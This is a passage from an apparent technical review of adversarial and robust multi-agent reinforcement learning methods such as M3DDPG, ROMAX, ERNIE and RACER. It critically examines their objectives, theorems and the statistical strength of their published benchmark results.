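Other methods keep the learned adversary but give it a reason to hold back. Lee and Lee return to the ratio from H∞ control. In their cost-to-disturbance ratio method, CoDRA, the learner minimises and the adversary maximises

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2}, \qquad J_1 = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad J_2 = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t\rVert^2\Big],$$

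where $c_t$ is the cost of the task and $w_t$ the adversary's force. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary then follows the gradient

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}.$$

A stronger force increases the ratio only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. Doubling every force quadruples $J_2$, so the ratio increases only if the cost more than quadruples. The ratio doesn't change the direction of the learner's gradient.

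Taken literally, this objective can push the adversary toward applying almost no force. Suppose a task has a cost of $c_0$ without any disturbance, and a force $w$ adds $kw^2$. The ratio is then $k + c_0/w^2$, which grows without limit as the force approaches zero. CoDRA's actual update adds 1 to both denominators to keep them away from zero. In a one-step version of this example, the adversary then increases its force if $k > c_0 + 1$ and reduces it otherwise. Whether it increases or reduces its force therefore depends on the units of the cost, even though the method has no explicit trade-off parameter.

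CoDRA uses DDPG with one critic for the cost and another for the squared force. Lee and Lee tested it on two simulated pendulums mounted on carts, training 20 agents per method. For testing, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. On the double pendulum, CoDRA agents fell in 8% of episodes under a force of 4, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. CoDRA's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best of those alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its lead over RARL was marginal.

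Training against random forces didn't produce the same result. With a force of 2, agents trained this way had a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. But even with no force, plain DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's. Every method trained for only 100,000 steps, so CoDRA's lead may partly come from learning the basic task faster.

CoDRA had no such advantage on the single pendulum. Its undisturbed cost was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for DDPG and 0.59 for RARL, and it came third of the six main methods under a force of 6. A constant force isn't a worst case, so neither test measures resistance to an adversary that reacts.

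Wu and colleagues instead discourage the adversary from causing a complete collapse. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the learner's reward and $R(s)$ is a measure of danger, which rises, for example, when a walker's torso drops below a set height. Suppose a fallen walker earns 0 and has a danger score of 0.8, while a stumbling one earns 0.7 and has a danger score of 0. The adversary receives $-0.8$ for the fall and $-0.7$ for the stumble, so it prefers to keep the walker stumbling. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the adversary no longer looks for the learner's worst case.

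RACER also changes how the critics learn. It uses two critics for each player and builds their targets from the lower of the two estimates, a common protection against overestimation. If they estimate 8 and 12, the target uses 8. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training widens such disagreements and makes the targets too low. They therefore add a penalty for disagreement:

$$\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)},$$

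where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the estimates, $S$ is their average absolute size and $\delta$ is a small constant. The paper calls this penalty approximately scale-invariant, but multiplying all rewards by 10 makes it about 10 times as large and the critics' main loss 100 times as large. The penalty therefore matters less when rewards are larger.

Wu and colleagues tested the agents by freezing them and training a new adversary against each one. The runner-up is the best of the other methods that faced such an adversary. Each cell shows the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

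| Task | RACER | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

RACER has the highest mean on all four tasks, but with only five runs, the differences are too small to show that it is better. A separate experiment on Walker-Run supports the idea behind its adversary more directly, because weakening the attack in dangerous states gave much higher returns than strengthening it there.

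### Several adversaries instead of one

A learner trained against a single adversary can end up prepared for only one style of attack. Gleave and colleagues saw this when new attackers defeated victims that had retrained against an earlier attacker. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Adversarial Populations*, address this by training the learner against a group of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. If some adversaries push a robot left and others push it right, the robot can't succeed by always leaning the same way.

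A policy can perform well on average against a population of adversaries and still do badly against the most dangerous one. Suppose one policy earns 10 against each of three adversaries and 2 against a fourth, while another earns 7 against all four. The averages are 8 and 7, so training on the average favours the first policy, although the second has the better worst case. Weighting the worst outcomes more heavily would reverse this choice, but training would then depend more on a few episodes. A population also doesn't help if all its members learn the same attack.

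### Other road users as adversaries

In driving, the adversary can control other vehicles instead of applying artificial forces, which is closer to M3DDPG's setting. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move and trains it to act as attackers. The model receives a label marking each road user as an attacker or ordinary traffic, and each scene has at most two attackers. The planner and the traffic model both choose from a fixed set of short movements, so their actions are discrete.

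When two attackers cooperate, the method estimates how much each one contributed by replaying the scene with one of them switched back to ordinary behaviour, and then with both switched back. Suppose the planner scores 10 in ordinary traffic, 7 when only car A attacks, 9 when only car B attacks and 4 when both do. Removing A from the pair raises the score by 5, and removing B raises it by 3, although B alone lowers it by only 1. Each attacker's reward combines its individual contribution with the 6-point drop the pair causes together.

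Training has two stages. The traffic model first learns to attack a fixed planner called Plan-R1, and then the planner trains against the frozen attackers. For each scene, the second stage uses an attack by one road user and another by two. It puts extra weight on whichever attack makes the planner do worse relative to its original version under the same attack. It also penalises the planner for driving worse, or very differently, in ordinary traffic.

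On InterPlan-LongTail, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions, the planner's score rose from 34.89 to 40.70. When the other traffic followed recorded paths, its score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 on the harder of two standard test sets and barely changed on the ordinary one, from 91.23 to 91.24. In a separate test, the attackers lowered the scores of all seven planners, including those they hadn't trained against.

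Nie, Mei and colleagues also provide direct evidence about instability by comparing their two-stage method with continually alternating updates of the planner and the attackers. Alternating updates took 2.35 times as much computing time and reached only 78.30 on the harder test set. One of the three alternating runs failed, while all three two-stage runs succeeded.

The frozen attackers learned to exploit the old planner, so they may miss weaknesses in the new one. They also aren't a global worst case against the old planner. The method selects them one after the other instead of comparing every pair, and more aggressive searches in the same study caused greater disruption, though with less realism. According to the paper, the method doesn't cover every scenario or guarantee safety.

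### When several agents are learning

RARL, OA-TD3, CoDRA, RACER and the driving method each protect a single learner, although the driving method's attackers control other vehicles. Extending a learned adversary to M3DDPG's setting would be harder. Each learner has its own reward, so four learners would need four adversaries, each controlling the other three agents. Each adversary would also have to keep adapting as its learner changed. If the adversaries acted in the environment, the learners would need separate practice episodes, because an agent can't follow its own policy and another learner's adversary at the same time.

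Li and colleagues used M3DDPG to train several learning agents, and Sun and colleagues used ROMAX. Han, Su and colleagues trained adversarial policies in a setting with several learning agents, but these adversaries altered observations instead of taking over co-agents' actions. ERNIE, by Bukharin and colleagues, was also designed for teams and doesn't need a learned adversary.

### ERNIE: penalising sensitivity

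ERNIE doesn't train an agent on its worst value. It searches for the small change in an agent's observation $o$ that changes the agent's response most, and penalises the size of that change:

$$R_\pi(o;\theta) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\, \pi_\theta(o)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two responses. For a deterministic policy, it is the distance between the two actions. Training minimises the usual policy loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The penalty does not depend on rewards, so it discourages a harmless change in behaviour as much as a dangerous one of the same size.

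The argument for this approach is that a policy that changes little when its observation changes little can't lose much reward. Suppose the total change in the policy's action probabilities is at most $L$ times the change in the state. If an adversary can alter each observation by at most $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the policy's value changes by at most

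$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 8. Values must lie between $-20$ and 20, so at $L\varepsilon = 0.05$ the bound reaches 40, the width of that range, and is uninformative. It also assumes finitely many states and actions. With a deterministic policy and continuous actions, even a tiny change of action moves all the probability from one action to another, so the bound isn't useful. The distance penalty is a reasonable substitute, but the theorem doesn't justify it.

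A second theorem shows that a smooth policy can be nearly optimal if rewards and transitions are smooth. Its bound on smoothness grows with the number of actions, so it doesn't carry over directly to continuous actions either.

ERNIE finds $\delta$ with $K$ steps of gradient ascent. Its Stackelberg update adds the attack's response to the ordinary gradient:

$$\frac{dR_\pi}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R_\pi}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R_\pi}{\partial \delta^K}\,\frac{\partial \delta^K}{\partial \theta}.$$

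A one-dimensional policy shows the effect. Let the action be $\theta o$ and the penalty $(\theta\delta)^2$, with $\theta = 1$. Starting from $\delta = 0.1$, one gradient step of size 0.5 doubles the perturbation to 0.2. If the update treats 0.2 as fixed, the gradient for $\theta$ is 0.08. The full gradient is 0.16, because reducing $\theta$ makes the policy less sensitive and also shortens the attacker's next step. With a standard approximation, computing the full gradient takes only two backward passes. In Bukharin and colleagues' traffic-light tests, agents trained with the full gradient did better than those trained with the ordinary update.

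ERNIE-A, the extension for malicious actions, penalises the largest change in the team's Q-function when at most $K$ agents change their actions, where $K$ now counts agents instead of gradient steps:

$$R^A_\omega(s,\mathbf a) = \max_{D(\mathbf a,\mathbf a')\le K} \big(Q_\omega(s,\mathbf a) - Q_\omega(s,\mathbf a')\big)^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the number of agents whose actions differ, and $\omega$ denotes the critic's weights. The penalty therefore flattens the critic itself. That may help if the critic overestimates how much one agent matters, but it can also hide a real dependence. In the matching game, a critic that hardly responds to the teammate's action gives the learner little incentive to match it.

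The search that Bukharin and colleagues describe in detail is for discrete actions. It tries each alternative action for each agent and builds the set of changes greedily instead of checking every combination. With four agents and five actions each, it needs about 20 evaluations per changed agent. They found that changing one agent's action was enough to improve robustness. In their tests, four agents controlled traffic lights on a two-by-two road grid, and an adversary changed a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. ERNIE-A earned a higher reward than the two methods they compared it with.

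For continuous actions, they suggest replacing the count of changed agents with a distance and searching by projected gradient ascent. The adversary could then spread small changes over the whole team, whereas the discrete version allows a few agents to behave completely differently.

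## Do agents trained this way hold up in tests?

Researchers test trained agents in two main ways. In a match, the agents play against opponents trained with another method. In an attack, a tester freezes the agents and trains a best-response attacker from scratch to lower the agents' reward.

Matches show how an agent performs against opponents it did not train with, but the result depends on which opponents the tester picks. Those opponents also learned to play the game, not to exploit one particular agent's weaknesses. One of Littman's football-playing agents had the best record against a hand-written opponent but won no games against a challenger trained to beat it.

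Attacking an agent tests directly for weaknesses, but it can miss them. If attackers lower one agent's return to 3 and another's only to 5, the second agent may be more robust, or its attacker may be poorly trained.

In both kinds of test, a high score under attack can also come from ordinary skill. An agent whose return falls from 10 to 6 under attack loses more than one whose return falls from 6 to 5, but it still has the higher return. A useful test therefore includes scores with and without the attack.

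### The original tests

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games from the particle world that Lowe and colleagues had used for MADDPG: physical deception, covert communication, keep-away and predator-prey. Each game has a team of two or three cooperating agents and a single adversary. In keep-away, two agents aim to reach a landmark while pushing away an adversary that tries to occupy it. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two large obstacles.

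The experiments used MADDPG's training settings and tested three step sizes for M3DDPG. Every test used the same 2,500 starting arrangements of agents and landmarks, so no method could benefit from easier starts.

Each method's team played against each method's adversary. In all four games, the team's score was highest when M3DDPG had trained the team and MADDPG the adversary, and lowest when the methods were swapped. M3DDPG was therefore at least as good as MADDPG in both roles, whichever method had trained the opponent. The result is stronger because MADDPG's teams had the advantage of training against MADDPG adversaries. However, the paper reports only scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the size of the gain in actual reward is unclear.

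Li and colleagues made the attacks harsher by giving the new adversaries the negative of the team's reward. An ordinary adversary may have goals other than hurting the team, since these games aren't generally zero-sum. Each game has only one adversary and the team was frozen, so training the adversary was a single-agent problem. They could therefore use ordinary DDPG, and they trained the adversaries until their results stopped changing. The M3DDPG teams earned more reward against them than the MADDPG teams in all four games.

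These attackers could use their full range of actions, whereas M3DDPG trains against small deviations from normal behaviour, so the result is better than one would expect from the training method. But since the M3DDPG teams also did better in ordinary matches, some of their advantage under attack may come from general skill rather than robustness.

The attacks also differed in difficulty. In covert communication, a team with a high score does well partly because the secret key protects it. In physical deception, a good attacker can work out which landmark is the target by watching how the frozen team starts to move.

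A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't state how many times each method was trained. Testing on 2,500 starting arrangements averages out most of the luck in individual games, but it doesn't reduce the luck in training. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across games, the average over 2,500 games has a standard error of only 0.2. But if retraining the same method would typically shift that average by 2 points, one training run per method can't establish a 2-point advantage.

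Choosing the step size may also have favoured M3DDPG, because it had three settings to choose from and MADDPG had one. Even if the setting made no difference, the best of three runs would beat an average run by about 0.85 times the standard deviation between runs. Evaluating the chosen setting on fresh training runs would remove this advantage, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

### Matches between three methods

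Sun and colleagues published results from a fuller set of matches, with actual rewards, for predator-prey and physical deception. They trained MADDPG, M3DDPG and their own ROMAX five times each. For each matchup, they played all five runs on one side against all five on the other, with ten games per pairing, so each result is an average over 250 games.

The table gives the average reward per time step in predator-prey. The first number in each cell is the predators' reward and the second is the prey's.

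| Predators | MADDPG prey | M3DDPG prey | ROMAX prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | $-0.017$ / $-0.550$ | $0.160$ / $-0.502$ | $0.031$ / $-0.406$ |
| M3DDPG | $0.307$ / $-0.718$ | $0.250$ / $-0.609$ | $-0.043$ / $-0.290$ |
| ROMAX | $0.560$ / $-1.093$ | $0.428$ / $-0.936$ | $0.132$ / $-0.477$ |

In physical deception, the first number is the adversary's reward and the second is the team's.

| Adversary | MADDPG team | M3DDPG team | ROMAX team |
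|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | $-0.795$ / $0.482$ | $-0.689$ / $0.248$ | $-0.814$ / $0.338$ |
| M3DDPG | $-0.742$ / $0.225$ | $-0.819$ / $0.467$ | $-0.839$ / $0.271$ |
| ROMAX | $-0.572$ / $0.128$ | $-0.613$ / $0.133$ | $-0.512$ / $0.283$ |

Sun and colleagues scored each method overall by adding up its rewards in both roles. In predator-prey, for example, M3DDPG's predators earned a total of 0.514 and its prey $-2.047$, for an overall score of $-1.533$. These totals include matches in which the same method trained both sides. The second and fourth rows below leave those matches out.

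| Overall score | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, all matches | $-2.187$ | $-1.533$ | $-0.053$ |
| Predator-prey, other methods only | $-1.620$ | $-1.174$ | $0.292$ |
| Physical deception, all matches | $-1.463$ | $-1.552$ | $-0.805$ |
| Physical deception, other methods only | $-1.150$ | $-1.200$ | $-0.576$ |

Either way, ROMAX comes first in both games, while M3DDPG beats MADDPG in predator-prey and falls slightly below it in physical deception. That last gap of 0.089 is too small to mean much, because the combined standard error of the individual results is about 0.08.

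Neither way of adding up the scores is entirely fair. Including same-method matches lets agents play against a familiar kind of opponent, but leaving them out means the methods face different opponents. ROMAX, for instance, no longer faces its own strong predators. The fairest way to compare M3DDPG with MADDPG is to look only at their matches against ROMAX, which neither had met in training.

M3DDPG's results in those matches are mixed. Its prey did better than MADDPG's ($-0.936$ against $-1.093$), but its predators did worse ($-0.043$ against $0.031$). Each gap is about two standard errors. In physical deception, the two methods were within one standard error of each other in both roles. Even the predator-prey gaps are uncertain, because each result comes from only five training runs per side. If the published standard errors treat all 250 games as independent, they are too small.

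The physical deception results also conflict with the original paper, in which M3DDPG's team did best against MADDPG's adversary. In these results, M3DDPG's team earned 0.248 against that adversary, while MADDPG's own team earned 0.482.

M3DDPG's team depended on familiar opponents about as much as MADDPG's did. It earned 0.467 against its own method's adversaries, 0.248 against MADDPG's and 0.133 against ROMAX's. MADDPG's team earned 0.482 against its own method's adversaries, 0.225 against M3DDPG's and 0.128 against ROMAX's. M3DDPG was designed to reduce this dependence, but in this game there is almost no sign that it did. ROMAX's team was more consistent, earning between 0.271 and 0.338 against the three methods' adversaries.

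ROMAX also won all eight comparisons in which it and one other method faced the same unfamiliar opponent. This is good evidence that its agents were stronger than the M3DDPG agents in this experiment. It's weaker evidence that convex relaxation is better than a gradient step, because the paper doesn't report M3DDPG's step size or describe how it was chosen.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the step size may explain M3DDPG's poor result in physical deception, since a value that suits one game may not suit another. That's plausible, given the instability that Li and colleagues had already reported. But Sun and colleagues don't give results for several step sizes, so readers can't tell whether M3DDPG was badly tuned or doesn't work well in this game.

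### New predators against a fixed prey

In their attack test, Sun and colleagues trained both sides of predator-prey with each method, froze the prey and used MADDPG to train new predators against it. They repeated this with three seeds. The ROMAX prey kept the highest return as the predators improved, while the M3DDPG and MADDPG prey performed similarly. They again give step-size tuning as a possible reason.

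This does not necessarily contradict the original attack test in the same game, because the roles were reversed. Li and colleagues froze the three predators and trained a single prey to escape them, while Sun and colleagues froze the prey and trained three predators to catch it. M3DDPG may well make predators more robust without doing the same for prey.

Coordination between attackers may explain this difference. M3DDPG chooses each perturbation without taking account of the others, so it doesn't specifically prepare a prey for three predators closing off an escape route together. A single prey attacking frozen predators has no partners to coordinate with. Neither paper tests this explanation. The similarity between M3DDPG and MADDPG could also be chance, since the results come from three seeds and are shown only as curves.

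The two attacks may also have used different rewards. Li and colleagues gave the attacker the negative of its victims' reward. Sun and colleagues describe predators that try to exploit the prey, but don't state whether the predators received their usual reward or the negative of the prey's.

### Tests with noisy observations

Bukharin and colleagues compared M3DDPG with ERNIE, their own method, in four particle-world tasks. They reimplemented M3DDPG in PyTorch because the original used TensorFlow, and tuned its step size separately for each setting, between 0.00001 and 0.01. This tuning was more careful than in the other comparisons, but the range leaves out 0.1, the largest value Li and colleagues tried.

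The tests added noise to the cooperating agents' observations but not their opponents'. ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG in every task. M3DDPG also gave some protection, which surprised Bukharin and colleagues because it was designed to protect against harmful actions, not noisy observations. Their paper shows the rewards only as curves, averaged over five runs.

The result is less surprising in a team. If a teammate slightly misjudges its position, its movement will be slightly off, and the others will face the kind of small deviation that M3DDPG trains them to handle. But M3DDPG doesn't train an agent to cope with errors in its own observations, and ERNIE does so directly, so the comparison favours ERNIE. A separate test in which agents acted maliciously would have suited M3DDPG better, but it used the traffic-light task and didn't include M3DDPG.

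The same study tested M3DDPG in larger teams. It used a version of MADDPG in which each agent responds to the average of the others rather than to each one, and it lists training settings for 3, 6, 15 and 30 agents. ERNIE earned higher rewards than M3DDPG, and its rewards fell less as the noise increased. These tests had many more agents than the original ones, but the task, moving to landmarks, was still simple.

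ERNIE's traffic-light results show why reporting scores without a disturbance matters. The table gives the average reward for four traffic lights trained with COMA alone, an existing multi-agent method, and with COMA plus ERNIE. Values closer to zero are better.

| Test condition | COMA | COMA with ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | $-93.97$ | $-78.39$ |
| Slight observation noise | $-108.05$ | $-86.37$ |
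| Heavy observation noise | $-113.24$ | $-102.45$ |
| Cars at 30 metres per second | $-108.45$ | $-91.73$ |

ERNIE has a higher reward than plain COMA in every row. Under slight noise, its reward also fell less from the training condition, by 7.98 compared with 14.08. Under heavy noise, it fell more, by 24.06 compared with 19.27, and ERNIE stayed ahead only because it started with a higher reward.

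ERNIE's success also depended on the method it was added to. Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained traffic lights to fill larger road grids. With QCOMBO, a Q-learning method, ERNIE improved the reward from $-401.64$ to $-217.21$ on a four-by-four grid and from $-320.66$ to $-152.60$ on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, it slightly worsened the reward, from $-384.17$ to $-394.14$ on the smaller grid and from $-330.55$ to $-337.25$ on the larger one, although Bukharin and colleagues write that ERNIE again outperformed the baselines.

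Another experiment compared ten training runs of each method, each from a different starting point, and ranked the results. The best runs were about equally good for all methods, but ERNIE's worst runs were better than the other methods' worst runs. A single run of each method could easily have failed to show this difference.

M3DDPG doesn't prepare agents for adversaries that know the true state and choose which false state each agent observes. Han and colleagues study this stronger threat and report that their method, RMA3C, outperformed existing methods under both random and adversarial changes to the observed states.

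They also prove that against such adversaries there isn't always a policy that is best in every state, because an agent may have to accept a lower value in one state to protect itself in another. One agent can then be more robust than another from some starting positions and less robust from others. They instead maximise the worst-case value averaged over starting states, so a ranking by this standard can change with the choice of starting states. A shared set of starts, like the 2,500 in the original M3DDPG tests, is therefore especially useful.

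### Small attacks on an altered M3DDPG

*SAJA* contains the most detailed published figures for M3DDPG under direct attack, in a game where three agents chase one prey. They are for the paper's own version of M3DDPG, which has a shared critic and a joint perturbation. The attacks could change each observed number by up to 0.02 and each component of an action by up to 0.05.

The table compares this version with MADDPG. The "actions" columns give the team's reward when the attack altered only actions, and the "both" columns when it altered observations and actions.

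| Agents attacked | MADDPG, actions | M3DDPG, actions | MADDPG, both | M3DDPG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134.59 | 136.30 | 134.59 | 136.30 |
| 1 | 130.08 | 132.94 | 131.04 | 131.06 |
| 2 | 128.85 | 133.14 | 128.50 | 127.76 |
| 3 | 129.74 | 129.45 | 127.26 | 127.37 |

Each figure averages 2,500 episodes. Rewards varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 70, so the standard error is about 1.4 for each average and about 2 for the difference between two averages. Only the gap of 4.29, when two agents' actions were under attack, is larger than two standard errors, and one such gap among several comparisons could easily be due to chance. Random changes to one agent's actions even appeared to raise M3DDPG's reward, to 138.81.

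When the combined attack targeted one, two and three agents, M3DDPG's reward fell by 3.85%, 6.27% and 6.55% from its level without an attack, while MADDPG's fell by 2.64%, 4.52% and 5.44%. *SAJA* cites this as support for its suggestion that adversarial training can make agents easier to attack. However, with three agents under attack, the two teams earned almost exactly the same reward. M3DDPG's loss was larger because its reward without an attack was slightly higher, at 136.30, and the difference between the two teams' rewards without an attack is within the margin of error.

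For attacks on M3DDPG's observations alone, the results for one and two attacked agents have the same mean and standard deviation to two decimal places, which is a small sign of a reporting mistake.

The test is also a poor guide to the original M3DDPG because the agents in this version probably trained against much smaller action changes than the attack used. With a step size of 0.001, the critic gradient would have needed a length of 50 to move an action by 0.05 during training. This might explain why the agents behaved so much like MADDPG agents. The experiment's five random seeds were also repeated evaluations of a trained team, not repeated training runs.

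### How strong is the evidence?

The best evidence for M3DDPG is still its original paper, which used strong attackers and found an advantage in all four games but didn't report the number of training runs. Sun and colleagues ran matches using five training runs per method and found no consistent advantage over MADDPG. Bukharin and colleagues and *SAJA* tested different threats, and *SAJA* also changed the algorithm. None of these later studies repeated the original attack, in which a newly trained adversary receives the negative of a frozen team's reward. M3DDPG may make agents more robust in some games and roles, but these results don't establish that it does so reliably.

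More training runs would help most. If each method's average score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, two methods have to differ by about $1.5\sigma$ to reach the usual 5% significance level with five runs each, and by about $2.3\sigma$ with three. Extra test games can't make up for too few runs, because they only measure the same trained agents more precisely.

A fair comparison would also give MADDPG as many tuning attempts as M3DDPG, and perhaps as much computing time. In Bukharin and colleagues' implementation, 50 episodes of a three-agent task took MADDPG 1.127 seconds, ERNIE 1.829 seconds and M3DDPG 3.250 seconds. MADDPG could therefore have trained on nearly three times as many episodes as M3DDPG in the same time.

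None of these comparisons includes what may be the most informative control, a version of M3DDPG that moves co-agents' actions the same distance in a random direction. Random noise did little to protect image classifiers, but it might work better in these games. If random changes worked as well as harmful ones, M3DDPG's benefit would come from training with more varied co-agents, and the critic's gradient would be unnecessary.

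The tests should also use stronger attacks, with many attackers tuned separately for each frozen team, as in Andam and colleagues' tests of single agents. Running the attacks both within the training radius and over the full range of actions would distinguish agents that fail within the radius, and so haven't learned what their training was meant to teach, from those that fail only outside it, where they weren't trained.

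Finally, the games are small. The original tests had three or four agents, and the episodes in Sun and colleagues' experiments lasted 25 steps. They argue that predator-prey and physical deception closely match real robot missions, such as chasing an intruder or guarding valuable property, but they tested their agents only in simulation. Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on simulated drones, but compared it with an algorithm other than M3DDPG. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a larger collection of tasks for testing robust reinforcement learning, reports multi-agent baselines only for MAPPO and IPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO. The simulated MuJoCo robots that Pham and colleagues attacked would be a natural next test, since MADDPG can already train them.

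## What does preparing for the worst cost a team?

All four games in the original M3DDPG tests included an opponent, so some preparation for hostile behavior made sense. In a purely cooperative team, the same training prepares an agent for sabotage by its own partners, so the agent learns to avoid plans that depend on them.

### A joint task and a solo task

Suppose two agents each choose between a joint task and a solo task. The joint task yields a reward of 10 if both agents contribute and 0 if only one does. The solo task yields 3 whatever the partner does.

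An agent that plans for the full-range worst case assumes that its partner won't contribute. The joint task is then worth 0, so the agent chooses the solo task, which is worth 3. If the partner contributes with probability $p$, the joint task has an expected value of $10p$, which is more than 3 when $p$ exceeds 0.3. With a partner that contributes nine times out of ten, the agent gets 3 points when it could expect 9.

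This pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. M3DDPG trains every agent on the same kind of objective, so both agents may settle on the solo task. Then $p$ is 0, and an agent that tries the joint task while exploring gets no reward.

A small perturbation radius makes this outcome less likely. Suppose the partner's effort ranges from 0 to 1 and the joint task's reward is 10 times that effort. If the partner normally gives full effort, an adversary with radius $r$ lowers the reward to $10(1-r)$, which stays above the solo task's reward of 3 until $r$ reaches 0.7. But small losses can multiply. If the joint reward is instead 10 times the product of the partner's efforts over 12 steps, a radius of 0.1 lowers it to $10 \times 0.9^{12} \approx 2.8$, which is less than the solo reward.

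*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that large perturbations prevented M3DDPG from converging in fully cooperative tasks, and attributes this to the critic no longer being able to evaluate the current situation fairly. The team loses its cooperation whether it fails to learn, as here, or deliberately chooses the safe task. For a task with ten robots and continuous actions, the experimenters chose a step size of 0.001, the smallest of the three values in the original M3DDPG tests.

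### Why small perturbations to teammates may help

Li and colleagues write that ideally only competitors would need perturbing, but they found that perturbing teammates as well, by a smaller amount, improved the learned policies further. They give no separate figures for this, and the finding may not hold for a team without an opponent.

One possible explanation is that a small perturbation acts as regularisation, a mild pressure towards simpler or less sensitive solutions. Under the fixed-length rule, the linear approximation gives

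$$Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) \approx Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{j\ne i} \alpha_j \lVert g_j\rVert .$$

The learner trains on roughly its ordinary value minus a penalty for how sensitive that value is to its co-agents' actions. Suppose two plans are both worth 10, but a teammate's deviation lowers the value by 20 per unit under the first plan and 5 per unit under the second. With a deviation of $\alpha = 0.1$, the plans are worth 8 and 9.5, so the learner picks the second and loses nothing when the teammate behaves normally.

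The formula also limits the loss from this caution. If the best ordinary plan has a gradient of length $G$ for a single teammate, the plan with the highest penalised value can be at most $\alpha G$ worse in ordinary play. For $G = 20$, that is 2 points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.02 points at $\alpha = 0.001$. This limit covers a single decision, but the critic's targets apply the penalty again at every later step.

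### Treating friends and foes differently

The simplest way to avoid suspicion of teammates is to tell the learner who its teammates are. *Friend-or-Foe Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2020) adapts an older method, Friend-or-Foe Q-learning, to MADDPG. Write $a_F$ for the actions of the learner's friends and $a_E$ for those of its foes. The basic objective is

$$\max_{a_i,\,a_F}\;\min_{a_E}\; Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_F, a_E).$$

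The method works with continuous actions. The paper reports that it outperformed baselines in four scenarios and in two experiments on how performance changes with scale.

In the joint task, an agent that follows this objective always contributes, because the objective assumes that its partner will too. This replaces the assumption that $p = 0$ with the assumption that $p = 1$, which is still wrong for a partner that contributes one time in five. The objective can also fail when several joint plans are equally good. Two robots that meet in a corridor can both pass on the left or both pass on the right, but if each assumes that the other will match its choice, they may choose different sides. The objective gives no protection if someone takes over a teammate, because it still assumes that the teammate will cooperate.

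### Learning which teammate has turned hostile

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, let agents work out during play whom to trust. At the start of each episode, nature gives every agent a hidden type, cooperative or hostile. A hostile agent can take any action. Write $\theta$ for the list of types, $H$ for what an agent has observed so far, $\pi$ for the team's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the hostile one. The agents then solve

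$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

The minimum covers only the agents that are hostile under $\theta$, and the average weights each possibility by the agent's current belief.

Suppose a partner in the joint task is hostile with probability 0.1. A hostile partner never contributes, and an honest one accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time. At first, the joint task is worth $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 10 = 8.55$. After one missed contribution, the probability of hostility rises to 0.69 by Bayes' rule. The joint task is then worth 2.95, so the agent switches to the solo task.

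Li, Guo and colleagues argue that M3DDPG and ROMAX are too conservative because they assume that all the other agents are hostile, which is unlikely. If each of three co-agents turns hostile independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one does is 27%, but the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But this comparison leaves out the perturbation radius. M3DDPG trains against co-agents that are all slightly hostile, which isn't obviously more pessimistic than training against one completely hostile co-agent.

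The paper proves that, as time goes to infinity, acting on updated beliefs does at least as well as acting on the initial ones, because the beliefs converge to the true types. A real episode may be too short for the beliefs to converge, and if a hostile agent behaves normally until a critical moment, its earlier actions don't reveal its type.

The tests used a small matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle, all with discrete actions and one hostile agent at a time. Under ordinary conditions, the method, EIR-MAPPO, performed as well as MAPPO, the algorithm it builds on. Averaged over several kinds of attack and failure, its reward was 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% higher than the baselines' in the three games, respectively. It was as robust to trained attackers as a version that knew which agent was hostile, so uncertainty about whom to trust had little effect on its robustness in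 these games.

### Reacting less to everyone

MIR3, the method in the mutual-information paper, doesn't need to identify an adversary or train against one. It changes the team's reward to

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is what the agents have seen and done so far. The mutual information $I$ measures how much this history reveals about the next action. It is zero if an agent acts the same way whatever it has seen. The penalty therefore discourages agents from reacting to each other, so a hostile teammate has less influence over them.

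Some reactions are useful, however. Suppose the partner in the joint task is visibly absent half the time. An agent that contributes only when the partner is there averages 6.5, while one that always contributes averages 5. This reaction carries 0.69 natural-log units of information, so the penalty exceeds the gain of 1.5 once $\lambda$ is above about 2.2.

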